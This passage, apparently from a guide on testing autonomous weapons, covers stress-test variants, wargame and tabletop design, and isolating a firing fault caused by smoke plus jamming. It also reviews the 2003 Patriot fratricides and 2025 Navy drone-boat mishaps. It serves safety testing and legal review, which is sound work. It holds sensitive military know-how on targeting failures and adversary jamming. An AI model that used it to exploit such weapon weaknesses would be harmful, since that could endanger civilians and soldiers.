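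Plausibility checks can also remove the wrong cases. A language model that rejects unrealistic scenarios might reject a jammer hidden in an ambulance or a gunman carrying a broom, although deception works because it looks unlikely. The filter should remove only what is physically impossible or beyond the enemy's means, and a person who knows the enemy should review the rest. A search trained on past stress tests can miss realistic cases too. Tang and colleagues' model can combine and time its disturbances in new ways, but it chooses them from a fixed list that will not include new enemy tactics.

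Testers can reduce the problem by treating chance events and the enemy differently in the same search. They can keep the probabilities for wind, sensor noise and residents' movements, but give the enemy fixed limits, such as two jammers, ten minutes of transmission and whatever it could learn by watching the weapon for a day. Within those limits, the enemy may act in the most damaging way. Testers then search for failures that need little bad luck and little enemy effort. A failure that takes one cheap jammer and good timing should go near the top of the list, even if nobody has yet recorded an enemy doing it.

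## Playing the variants in wargames and exercises

A search program can give a simulated enemy two jammers and find the worst moment to switch them on, but a team has to put real captains in the situation to learn whether one who has just lost a vehicle will wait for the smoke to clear. Whoever programs a simulated captain will program what they expect him to do.

### When people have to play

A test team needs players when its question concerns one of four things:

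- *command decisions*, such as whether a commander withdraws the weapon once residents appear
- *supervision*, such as whether a supervisor with three other screens acts on an alert
- *enemy adaptation*, such as what Beta's officers try after seeing the weapon hold fire in smoke
- *legal judgement*, such as whether two lawyers with the same reports would allow the same attack.

If software makes the decisions instead, the event is simulation-assisted analysis and not a wargame, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*.

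A wargame cannot measure a weapon's failure rate. Suppose the rulebook gives the weapon a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a resident for a gunman in smoke, and the players see four such mistakes in 40 shots. The result only reproduces the rulebook's figure, which has to come from simulations and trials of the actual weapon.

The players' choices are not a random sample either, and no two games go the same way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) therefore advises that a game can show that something is plausible, but not that it is probable. A single game can still reveal a fault in the procedure. For example, a captain might leave the weapon switched on for six minutes after residents appear because the supervisor's warning went to the wrong radio channel.

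### The compendium's eight steps

Persi Paoli and colleagues set out a sequence for exercises that can range from a short internal meeting to an event lasting several days. It is closer to a guided discussion than to a full wargame because it doesn't require an opposing team or an umpire.

1. *Set the aim*, such as testing a policy, assessing a particular weapon or working out technical requirements.
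2. *Choose the context*: the type of conflict, then land, sea or air, then the scenario.
3. *Establish the baseline*. Participants read the narrative, agree on the starting condition of each variable and add their own country's doctrine and rules of engagement.
4. *Choose one role for the weapon*, and confirm its targets and intended effect.
5. *Analyse the situation*. Participants discuss how the law applies, where the weapon is most likely to break it, how much human judgement and control the context requires, and what safeguards and technical capabilities the weapon needs.
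6. *Change the conditions* or the weapon's role, and reassess the conclusions.
7. *Compare* the results across roles, levels of complexity, domains or countries.
8. *Record the findings*, including whatever still needs clarifying.

The fourth step is easy to rush. In the street with the apartment buildings, a weapon that attacks the command post may hit the wrong floor, while one that watches over infantry may hit Alpha's own soldiers. A group that slips from one role to the other without noticing will choose safeguards that suit neither.

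### Changing the conditions

In the sixth step, participants find out which of their conclusions depended on good conditions. Persi Paoli and colleagues let facilitators change several variables at once, but it is better to start by changing one at a time, as testers do in a trial, so the group can tell which one changed the lawyer's mind.

After each change, the group should return to its previous conclusion and decide whether to keep it, add a condition to it or drop it. It should then name the fact that led to this decision, not just record that the lawyer is less comfortable. If the group writes "We allowed this because the buildings were empty, and we no longer know that they are", an engineer can see what information the weapon's supervisor will need. Participants should write down their own answers before anyone speaks, because a group can quickly adopt a colonel's opinion.

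The facilitator also has to specify when the condition changes. If residents appear before anyone has switched the weapon on, the group must decide whether to use it. If they appear three minutes afterwards, somebody has to notice, tell the supervisor and stop the attack in time. A group may have a sensible rule for the first case and no procedure for the second, so both are worth discussing.

The order of the changes can influence the answers. A group that starts in good conditions and moves to bad ones in small steps may keep applying its original permission, because no single step seems serious enough to withdraw it. To check for this, organisers can have a second group start with the adverse condition and work back. They can also restore the favourable condition at the end and ask the first group whether it would still give the same permission. If it wouldn't, the group has probably noticed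 a risk that was there from the start.

### The facilitator's duties

The facilitator manages the procedure and does not contribute to the substance of the discussion. The main duty is to label every change to the baseline, including those that participants make without noticing. For example, if an engineer says "the thermal camera would pick them up" when the baseline weapon has no thermal camera, the facilitator should ask whether the group wants to assume one and record the answer.

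The facilitator must also keep the conditions consistent. If smoke now covers the façades, a drone on the same side of the street can't still send clear live video of the windows.

The facilitator must stay neutral, asking open questions such as "What would you do now, and why?" rather than leading ones such as "Surely nobody would fire here?" The choice and order of the changes can also steer the group, so it helps to fix both before the session and have a colleague check them.

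Persi Paoli and colleagues add duties that matter most in mixed or international groups. The facilitator should make sure that lawyers, officers, engineers and diplomats all contribute, and bring the discussion back to the mission when it turns into a general debate about autonomous weapons. Government participants should make clear whether they are stating a national position, analysing a hypothetical case or thinking aloud. The notes should not record who said what unless everyone agrees to it.

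### A session on the apartment buildings

In this invented session, an infantry officer, a military lawyer, an engineer and a weapon supervisor discuss Land-101. The weapon watches over Alpha's infantry and may fire at gunmen in the windows. Only the variable for civilians changes, and all the others stay favourable. The facilitator records the following:

| | Favourable | Uncertain | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
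| Information | The caretaker has counted every resident out, and Alpha has watched the doors since | The caretaker cannot account for twelve people from the middle floors | Soldiers can see all twelve on the lower floors, and four more people at the entrances |
| Decision | The weapon may fire at gunmen for ten minutes while the supervisor watches and can stop it | The supervisor must confirm every shot | The weapon may fire only at the middle and upper floors, for two minutes at a time, while the supervisor watches and can stop it |
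| Reason | There are no residents to mistake for gunmen | A figure at a middle-floor window may be a resident | The group knows where all the civilians are |
| Objection | A gunman may surrender | Confirmation takes five seconds, and gunmen appear for two | Residents may run upstairs |
| Follow-up | Test whether the weapon recognises surrender | Ask whether the infantry can wait for better information | Test whether the weapon can tell one floor from the next |

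The group expected its rule for the adverse condition to be the strictest, but its rule for the uncertain condition was stricter. In the adverse condition, civilians are certainly in the building, but the group knows which floors to avoid. Another group might well decide differently, for example because bullets and debris can fall on the people at the entrances. If this group had discussed only the favourable and adverse conditions, it would have missed how much its rules depend on knowing where people are.

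The objection to the uncertain rule is also a finding. If confirmation takes longer than a gunman stays at the window, the weapon can't protect the infantry under that rule. The officer may then keep the soldiers under cover and not use the weapon in this role.

### What changed experts' minds about human control

UNIDIR had already run exercises on a larger scale. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports on six regional exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 experts from 75 countries. Governments nominated some, and UNIDIR invited the others.

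The experts considered four attacks on land in a war between two states. The attacks differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether there were people in it, whether its location was known, and how great the risk was to civilians and to civilian infrastructure. UNIDIR divided each attack into five steps: finding the target, tracking it, making the final checks, engaging it and assessing the result. For each step, the experts chose one of four levels of control:

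- *Full direct control*: a person operates the system.
- *Human in the loop*: the system does the task but needs a person to approve specific actions.
- *Human on the loop*: the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene.
- *Human off the loop*: the system acts without supervision.

They made these choices once in the abstract and then again for each attack.

When the risk to civilians was high, lawyers tended to want direct control of the final checks, while engineers and officers would also consider a system that needed a person's approval. All three groups accepted looser control when the risk was low. Most experts wanted the strictest control over the engagement, except when the target's location was known and there was little or no risk to civilians. In that case, opinions were spread almost evenly across all four levels of control. The experts were most willing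 to accept autonomy in finding and tracking targets, though lawyers preferred human approval for these steps when the risk to civilians was higher. Few experts chose either full control or full autonomy for every step.

UNIDIR used these rough scores to start discussions and did not intend them as statistics. The attacks differed in five features with two settings each, but the exercises used only four of the 32 possible combinations, so nobody can separate the effect of a known location from that of a low risk to civilians. Engineers judged what was feasible, officers what was useful and lawyers what was legal, so a gap between their scores isn't necessarily a disagreement. The judgements of feasibility are also more than five years old.

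The lawyers who accepted less than direct control assumed that people could always communicate with the weapon. Jamming would make that assumption false, but it was not among the features that varied. Some officers saw the ability to operate without a communications link as an important advantage of autonomy, while others worried that the commander could no longer intervene if the link were lost. The obvious next exercise would repeat the four attacks with the link cut.

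### RAND's two games

Exercises like these end with opinions, whereas decisions in a wargame have consequences, so its designers need rules for how well the weapon works. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt at RAND, an American research organisation. The team adapted the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to represent a fight between a US company and a Russian one. They ran two games, the first with robotic combat vehicles that US soldiers operated remotely and the second with fully autonomous vehicles.

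Wallace and Mills (2021), in *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare*, describe the rules in more detail. The games were set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, and the US company attacked Russian troops in a concealed position. In the first game, each control vehicle could operate only two robots, and only with a direct line of sight and no electronic attack. The limit of two stopped the US players from concentrating their robots against one position. In the second game, the robots could move into good positions and detect, identify and engage targets without human help. Wallace and Mills quote RAND's statement that these vehicles "never failed to do what the players wanted".

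The remotely operated vehicles did worse than both the crewed and the autonomous ones because they had weaknesses that the other side could easily exploit. One weakness is that destroying a control vehicle also disables its robots (Keller, 2021, *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks*). Players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait. The Russian side could stay in place because surveillance and indirect fire, such as artillery, were relatively limited. The games were therefore a weak test of how an enemy would adapt.

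Wallace and Mills call the results little more than a foregone conclusion. Both worked for army organisations that were developing robotic vehicles, and they wanted the army to adopt such vehicles before full autonomy arrived. They therefore had an interest in the matter, but their objection is sound. Under the rules, the autonomous vehicles never failed and jamming always stopped the other kind, so the autonomous vehicles were almost bound to do better. The second game also removed the limit on numbers, so the two games differed in more than one respect.

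Tarraf and colleagues acknowledge that both the gameplay and the representation of AI could be more realistic. They recommend such games as a way for soldiers and engineers to develop requirements together. The discussions led players to change how they used the vehicles, but neither game measured how well a real vehicle would perform.

### How outcomes are decided

Every way of deciding outcomes involves assumptions about the weapon, and players can easily mistake these for findings.

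With a *fixed table*, the umpire looks up the result of each action. This is quick and consistent, but if the table makes the weapon fail whenever there is smoke, players will learn to avoid smoke and may mistake the table's rule for a fact about the weapon. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns against trusting combat tables from commercial games without checking their sources, because such games are designed to be fun and fair. A table for the street should use error rates from simulations and trials, with a separate rate for each condition.

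Dice add chance, but somebody still has to choose the odds, and the event that the team wants to study may not occur. If a weapon has a 10 per cent chance of a mistake on each shot and fires three times in a game, 73 per cent of games will have no mistakes. A team that wants to know how a commander reacts to a mistake should script one into the game.

An *expert umpire* can deal with moves that the tables don't cover, such as Beta's soldiers hanging wet blankets over the windows to hide from the thermal camera. But an umpire who distrusts autonomous weapons may make them fail at every opportunity. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that umpires can become a "dominant player". One safeguard is for two umpires to write down their rulings and reasons separately before comparing them. Some games let the players agree on the likely result, but then the outcome reflects what they already believe.

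A *simulation* can track details that no umpire could, such as which windows each soldier can see through the smoke. Its assumptions are also the hardest to spot. If a programmer has given the simulated weapon perfect recognition of civilians, its good record will look like a result of the exercise even though it was built in. Players and analysts should be able to find out afterwards why the simulation produced each outcome.

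Whatever the method, the team can test its most doubtful assumption by replaying the scenario with a different value. If that assumption is the weapon's error rate, for example, the team needs a more exact figure only if commanders decide differently in the replay.

Language models can now help to write variants and rule on moves, but they can tell a convincing story without following the rules. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a trial on 28 November 2025 that assessed models as umpires, players' assistants, players and scenario writers. When AI played a whole game by itself, it produced a coherent narrative but made critical procedural errors. When it worked with people, it taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. Rewriting the rules in a structured format made it considerably better at following them and made its rulings clearer.

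The centre's announcement gives no error rates, and newer models may do better. The result still suggests giving a model each condition as a separate entry with a defined value, and having a person or an ordinary program check that its rulings are consistent with those values. Even a model that follows every rule will give unrealistic results if the rules are unrealistic.

### Keeping the truth from the players

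In an uncertain variant, only the umpire knows whether there are residents on the middle floors. The umpire should decide this at random before the game and write the answer down. An umpire who decides during play may be tempted to put a family behind the window just after the weapon has fired, because it makes a better story.

The umpire can also give the truth away by hesitating or by asking "Are you sure?" One solution is to prepare written reports in advance and have someone who doesn't know the truth hand them out. The players should learn the weapon's error rate only as a real commander would, perhaps from a one-page test summary. After a strike, they may learn only that the shooting from the window has stopped.

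The Royal Navy used hidden information in this way during the Second World War. According to the UK handbook, its Western Approaches Tactical Unit ran games between 1942 and 1945 to develop tactics against German submarines. Players acting as escort commanders watched through a screen that showed only what they would have known in battle, and they could not see the submarines' tracks. The first games suggested that submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of attacking from outside the convoy, and this proved correct.

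Beta's players need their own restricted view and real freedom to act. NATO's handbook allows organisers to constrain the opposing side so that a game meets its objectives. That is reasonable when the game tests how Alpha's supervisor handles alerts, but to learn how an enemy would adapt, the organisers must let Beta spoil their plan.

### Playing again with different teams

The result of a single game may depend on one cautious captain or one lucky dice roll. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends running several games, perhaps with different players, scenarios or starting conditions, and generally favours games that are cheap, frequent and small. In the street scenario, each team could play all three civilian conditions, with new locations drawn for the residents each time. The three conditions can be played in six different orders, so six teams would be enough to cover each order once.

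The teams' reasons for their decisions are more informative than the number of teams that made each decision. If five of the six teams withdraw the weapon in the uncertain condition, that doesn't mean that 83 per cent of real commanders would. But if the sixth team kept the weapon active because it trusted an old report, the engineers could make the age of each report more prominent on the screen.

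The teams should differ in background, since officers with the same training may all make the same mistake. Players also need to feel free to fail. NATO's handbook notes that some players refuse to make any decision for fear of being judged. In these games, a nervous player may hold fire every time because it seems safest, which would give the false impression that supervisors are cautious.

Even many games can leave out something important. In 1950 Admiral Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told the Naval War College that its students had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. Organisers can reduce this risk a little by asking Beta's players after each game what they wanted to do that the rules did not allow. Any realistic answer can become a new variable in the next set of variants.

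## Learning from an adverse case

Suppose the weapon in the street fails run 10 of the 18-run array. That variant combines steady smoke, a jammer, defenders who move between floors and possible barricades, with the other three variables favourable. A figure appears at a third-floor window. The thermal camera picks up a warm upright shape but not what it is holding, so the weapon should hold fire, but it fires ten seconds later. The figure is a Beta rifleman, so no civilian is harmed, but the run counts as a failure because the weapon's sensors could not have established who he was.

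The testers now need to find out which conditions caused the failure, which part of the system is at fault, and what to do about it.

### Reproducing the failure

Before anyone changes anything, the team saves the logs, settings, software version and the simulator's random seed, the number it uses to generate every chance event in the run. Running the variant again with the same seed should produce the same shot. If it doesn't, something the testers don't control is affecting the result, such as two programs on the weapon's computer finishing in an order that varies between runs.

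The team then repeats the variant with new seeds to learn how often the weapon fails. If it fails in 30 per cent of runs, nine repeats have a 96 per cent chance of showing the failure at least once. On a range, the team can't reproduce the same wind, so the failure may not recur. The team should keep such a case open, because it can't yet tell a rare fault from a mistake by the range crew.

### Ruling out a fault in the test

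The simulator may have caused the failure. It might draw smoke that vanishes completely from one frame to the next, which real smoke never does, or wrongly deliver an old "confirm" message while the jammer is on. The program that scores the runs may also be wrong.

Engineers can check whether the simulator caused the order to fire by feeding the recorded images and messages into the weapon's actual computer on a bench and inspecting those inputs for anything impossible. They can then repeat a few runs with the real vehicle, using a smoke generator, mounting a camera in place of the gun, and disconnecting the supervisor's radio to imitate the jammer. If the software still gives the order to fire, the simulator was not the cause.

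Testers should check a sample of passes as carefully as they check failures. A team that looks for simulator errors only after failures will remove false failures but keep false passes, so the weapon will look better than it is.

### Restoring one condition at a time

Next, the testers go back to the failed variant and restore one of the four degraded conditions to favourable, leaving the rest unchanged. They do this for each degraded condition in turn. In this invented example, they run each row of the table ten times, and all ten runs give the same result.

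| Conditions | What the weapon does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failed variant: smoke, jammer, moving defenders, possible barricades | Fires without confirmation | Fail |
| Failed variant, but Alpha knows the layout | Fires without confirmation | Fail |
| Failed variant, but the defenders stay put | Fires without confirmation | Fail |
| Failed variant, but in clear air | Identifies the rifle and fires within its limits | Pass |
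| Failed variant, but with no jammer | Asks the supervisor, who tells it to hold fire | Pass |
| Smoke only | Asks the supervisor, who tells it to hold fire | Pass |
| Jammer only | Identifies the rifle and fires within its limits | Pass |
| Smoke and jammer only | Fires without confirmation | Fail |

The failure disappears when the testers either clear the smoke or switch off the jammer, so it requires both smoke and jamming. The last three rows confirm this with every other variable favourable. When both are present, the weapon requests confirmation, receives no reply, and treats ten seconds of silence as approval.

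Restoring one condition at a time doesn't always remove the failure. Suppose the weapon loses track of a gunman if smoke hides him and also if he changes floors. Either condition is enough to cause the failure, so the testers must restore both to remove it. If no single restoration helps, they should try pairs. Four degraded conditions make six pairs, and seven make 21. If all seven variables are adverse, testing each single restoration and each pair ten times takes 280 runs, or almost four days without a break on a range where each run takes twenty minutes. Most teams will do this in simulation and confirm only the important results in live tests.

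Three things can mislead the testers here.

An intermittent failure may disappear by chance. A weapon that fails one run in ten has a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten runs in any one row of the table, even if restoring the condition made no difference.

A new failure can also replace the old one. For example, a tired supervisor might approve the shot by mistake when the jammer is off. So the testers should compare what happened in each run as well as the scores.

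Uncertain conditions need care, because restoring one can change both the facts and what Alpha knows about them. If the failed run did have barricades, the testers should first give Alpha an accurate plan of them and leave them in place. If the failure disappears, the missing information was part of the cause. If it persists, the testers can remove the barricades too.

### Finding the part at fault

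The restored conditions show that smoke and jamming trigger the failure, but not which part of the system to repair. The fault may be in any of five places, each of which leaves different traces in the test data if the testers have recorded the right things.

| Place | Example in the street | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The software labels a broom as a rifle | Raw images, with each label and its confidence |
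| Combining evidence | The software merges a resident and a gunman into one track | Each sensor's separate output and the merged result |
| Decision rule | The software correctly registers "unidentified" and fires anyway | Which rule applied, and the values it used |
| Knowledge of its own degradation | The software registers clear air in thick smoke | Its estimates of visibility, link quality and position error, beside independent measurements |
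| Human handover | The alert appears behind another window on the supervisor's screen | When the system sent the alert, when the screen showed it and when the supervisor answered, with a video of the screen |

All these records need timestamps from the same clock. If the weapon's clock runs one second ahead of the supervisor's, an order to hold fire that arrived half a second too late will seem to have arrived in time, and the team will blame the software for ignoring it. The team also needs a separate record of the ground truth. Extra logging can slow the weapon's computer and change its behaviour, so engineers should leave the logging on in every run or measure its effect.

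The Department of Defense guidebook includes cognitive instrumentation, which records what an autonomous system perceives and decides internally, among its test methods. The department's manual on operational testing requires testers to document unexpected behaviour and to identify in their plans how the inputs and outputs of AI components have changed between versions. Without that history, testers can't tell whether a failure in March and another in June came from the same software.

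In the street example, according to the log, the thermal camera reported a person with an unknown object, so neither sensing nor the combination of evidence was at fault. The supervisor never received the request, but the software recorded the radio link as working, and the rule allowed the shot if there was no objection within ten seconds. That leaves the decision rule and the software's monitoring of its own degradation as the sources of the failure.

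Engineers can find out whether the fault is in the firing rule or the link monitor by replaying the run and correcting one value at a time. If the software holds fire once the link status is corrected to "down", the rule can handle a known outage and the fault is in the monitor. If it still fires, the rule is also wrong. The engineers should then change the rule and still repair the monitor, because other decisions may depend on it.

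A log is less helpful when a neural network mislabels a broom, because it records the label but not what caused it. To find the cause, the engineers have to vary the image and see what changes the label. They might move the broom, brighten the window or change the colour of the resident's sleeve.

### Choosing a response

A team can respond to an adverse case by repairing the system, narrowing the conditions in which commanders may use it, adding a human check, changing the requirement or accepting the risk. It can also combine these responses, commonly by narrowing the permitted conditions immediately and lifting the restriction once a repair has passed its retest.

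Repair is the obvious choice in the street scenario because the engineers know the cause and only need to make a small change, so that the weapon treats silence as an order to hold fire. But the repaired weapon may hold fire for as long as the jammer is on, leaving the infantry without cover, so the testers have to measure needless holds again as well as unconfirmed shots.

Restricting the conditions of use suits a fault that can't be repaired soon. The restriction works only if a person or the software can detect a forbidden condition in time, since smoke, for example, may arrive after the weapon is active.

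A human check would not have prevented this failure, because the jammer had cut the link to the supervisor. Where the link works, the team has to measure how many mistakes the supervisor catches in the conditions that cause them. Suppose the weapon proposes a wrong target in 5 per cent of smoky runs. A supervisor who catches 80 per cent of these mistakes brings the rate down to 1 per cent. If the supervisor sees the same blurred picture as the software and catches only 20 per cent, the rate is still 4 per cent.

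Changing the requirement is legitimate if the expected behaviour was wrong, but it's also the easiest way to turn a failure into a pass. Someone independent of the developer should approve the change and give a reason that would have been convincing before the run, such as that no supervisor can read the alert in five seconds. If the only reason is that the system can't meet the requirement, that is a reason to restrict or reject the system instead.

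The last option is for a named person with the right authority to accept the risk in writing. The document should give the variant, the estimated failure rate, who might be harmed and a date for reviewing the decision. A commander may decide that infantry can tolerate some needless holds, but cannot waive a legal duty to civilians. If using the weapon in smoke would break the law, no one can accept the risk, however rarely smoke occurs.

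### Operating limits and legal reviews

A safe limit needs a margin beyond the setting at which a failure was found. Suppose that in live trials the weapon stops identifying rifles reliably when visibility falls below 110 metres. Its smoke sensor may overestimate visibility by 20 metres. In gusts, visibility can fall by 10 metres a second, and the weapon takes three seconds to stop an engagement, which adds 30 metres to the margin. The limit for firing without the supervisor should therefore be at least 160 metres.

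Engineers can build that limit into the software, and the armed force can add it to the manual, the training and the orders for using the weapon. The limit then needs its own test, in which visibility drops below 160 metres just after the weapon has selected a target. The Department of Defense manual also requires a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the surroundings that may call for more testing. A new camera or a different kind of smoke could make the 160-metre figure wrong.

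The finding also matters to the lawyers who review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons too. Persi Paoli and colleagues list support for national legal reviews among the purposes of the compendium. Discussing its scenarios can help the lawyers see which questions to ask, but they need test results to answer them.

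A useful file on the street scenario would contain the failed variant, the expected behaviour, the number of runs and failures, the cause, the proposed limit and the evidence that the limit works. The lawyers might then approve the weapon on condition that it fires only with a working link when visibility is below 160 metres. They might instead decide that no limit is precise enough for a building with residents in it. The evidence covers only the version the team tested, so the lawyers should review the file again if an update changes how the weapon selects targets.

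### Retesting

The failed case joins a permanent set of tests that every later version has to pass. Programmers call this regression testing because it catches old faults that return.

Testers have to rerun the whole set after a repair, since a change in one place can cause a failure in another. This is especially important for software that learns from data. According to the manual, training on the same data several times may produce different models, so a retrained classifier might recognise brooms in smoke but be worse than before at recognising raised hands in clear air.

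Passing the permanent set is not enough, because the developers know what is in it. They could add a rule that makes the weapon hold fire at third-floor windows whenever it detects a jammer 400 metres away. The weapon would then pass run 10 but be no safer on the next street. Developers can do much the same thing unintentionally by adjusting the software until it passes the known cases.

The testers should therefore write new cases of the same kind and not show them to the developers. In these cases, the weapon again has poor visibility and no contact with its supervisor, but other details change. Dust might replace the smoke, a broken antenna might replace the jammer, and the figure might be in a doorway. The testers should write these cases before they send the failure report, so that the developers' explanation of the failure doesn't influence the new cases.

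Suppose the old version failed all ten runs of the known case and 30 of 100 held-back cases. The new version passes all ten runs. If it still fails 27 of the held-back cases, the developers have fixed the known case but not the underlying fault. If it fails only two, they have probably fixed most of the problem.

Held-back cases become less useful as developers learn about them. Developers who need to understand the remaining two failures have to see those cases, which then belong in the permanent set. Even a score alone reveals something about the cases if developers can submit twenty versions and keep the one that scores best. The team should limit the number of attempts and keep writing new cases. In the manual, the independent test set is also expected to grow over time. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and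 error, so testers of weapons that use either must write their own retesting rules.

### Studying the passes

A lucky pass can conceal a fault. In one run, the weapon correctly holds fire when it encounters a resident carrying a broom. According to the log, the software's confidence that she was a gunman was 89 per cent, just below its firing threshold of 90. The testers run the case another twenty times with slightly different light, and the weapon fires in seven of those runs.

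A run can also pass because the supervisor was lucky. If she happened to glance at the right screen just before the weapon would have fired, the whole system passed, but the software still made a mistake that it will make again when she is looking elsewhere.

A weapon can also pass because it would have held fire whatever the evidence. Testers can detect this by pairing each run in which the weapon should hold fire with a similar run in which it should fire.

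Nobody has time to study every pass. It is reasonable to study all the passes in which the software came close to a different decision or a person stepped in, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because when a system is confidently wrong, its decision doesn't look close.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles, and much of its operation was automatic. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar. In the other case, Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

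The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. They describe a combination of conditions that a test team could have written as a variant:

- The aircraft's transponder, which should have answered coded radio queries by identifying it as friendly, did not respond. The likeliest reason was a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
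- The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its only contact with headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado was descending towards its base, and its flight path matched the computer's criteria for a radar-homing missile. These were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.
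- The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms.

The remaining factors were the rules of engagement, the planning of routes through the airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without a working transponder.

The inquiry's reasoning resembles a test that restores one favourable condition at a time. It found that an encrypted reply from the aircraft would have prevented the engagement. If the system's crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. With a better picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. These are judgements, not experimental results, but they suggest that the failure needed several conditions at once.

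US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, and an investigation that ended there would have led only to better transponders. Patriot's software also counted a missing reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. Like the weapon in the street, it assigned a meaning to a silence that had an innocent cause.

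Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. FlightGlobal reported that they had less than a minute and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at under ten seconds. The difference matters when designing a human check, because a crew might be able to call a neighbouring battery in a minute but not in ten seconds.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. It judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, since Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and none did any damage. But the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The panel estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one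 in a million would be expected to produce two mistakes in two million observations. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

The panel also noted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18 to the public, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

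#### What the inquiries changed

The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended a transponder check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning that works in every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification and communications, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control for Patriot's operators, supported by new software, displays and training.

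According to Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, the Army then wrote new software and tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, which would take firing decisions away from two people in a van. In the 2006 operational test of these changes, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still frequent. Crews had not been trained adequately for the test, and organisers rewrote some events to work around their weaknesses. This made it hard to tell whether a poor result came from the system or its operators.

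Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles. Engineers had not fully fixed this in later versions of the software, and crew training had not covered it. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made matters worse by encouraging its users to trust it without question.

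Hawley also identifies a gap in how the Army followed up its test results. Equipment faults required a formal correction plan, with an independent evaluator monitoring progress, but faults in training or procedures required no such plan, so people could label a problem "training" and leave it alone. Hawley specialises in human performance and argues for giving it more weight, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about operator control, and the mistakes in the 2006 test support them. A team that traces a fault to the human handover should therefore give it an owner and a deadline, as it would for a software fault.

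### Failures in recent trials

In July 2025, two uncrewed boats from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea, collided during a US Navy test off California. According to Reuters, one stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

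The public knows little about the causes. One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, but nobody has said publicly that this software caused either accident. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

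Outsiders can't tell from the report of the collision whether the second boat detected the first, so they don't know whether the fault was in sensing, in the decision or in the connection between two companies' software. A test team could still write a variant that puts a stalled boat in the path of a moving one, then varies the visibility, the radio link and whether the stalled boat is still transmitting its position. Runs with two boats from the same manufacturer would help show whether the connection between different companies' software matters.

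Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) on a related failure in a May 2025 trial. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

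A boat that stops in a shipping lane or in front of another drone is dangerous, even if idling may have seemed a safe response to a software problem. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to support mechanisms that switch a system to a safer mode when it performs badly. Which mode is safer depends on the situation, so the description of expected behaviour should specify where a boat may stop, how it warns others and who recovers it.

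In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office published an unclassified version of a 2025 report criticising the Navy's wider effort to develop robotic and autonomous systems. The auditors said the Navy must improve its development process (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*).

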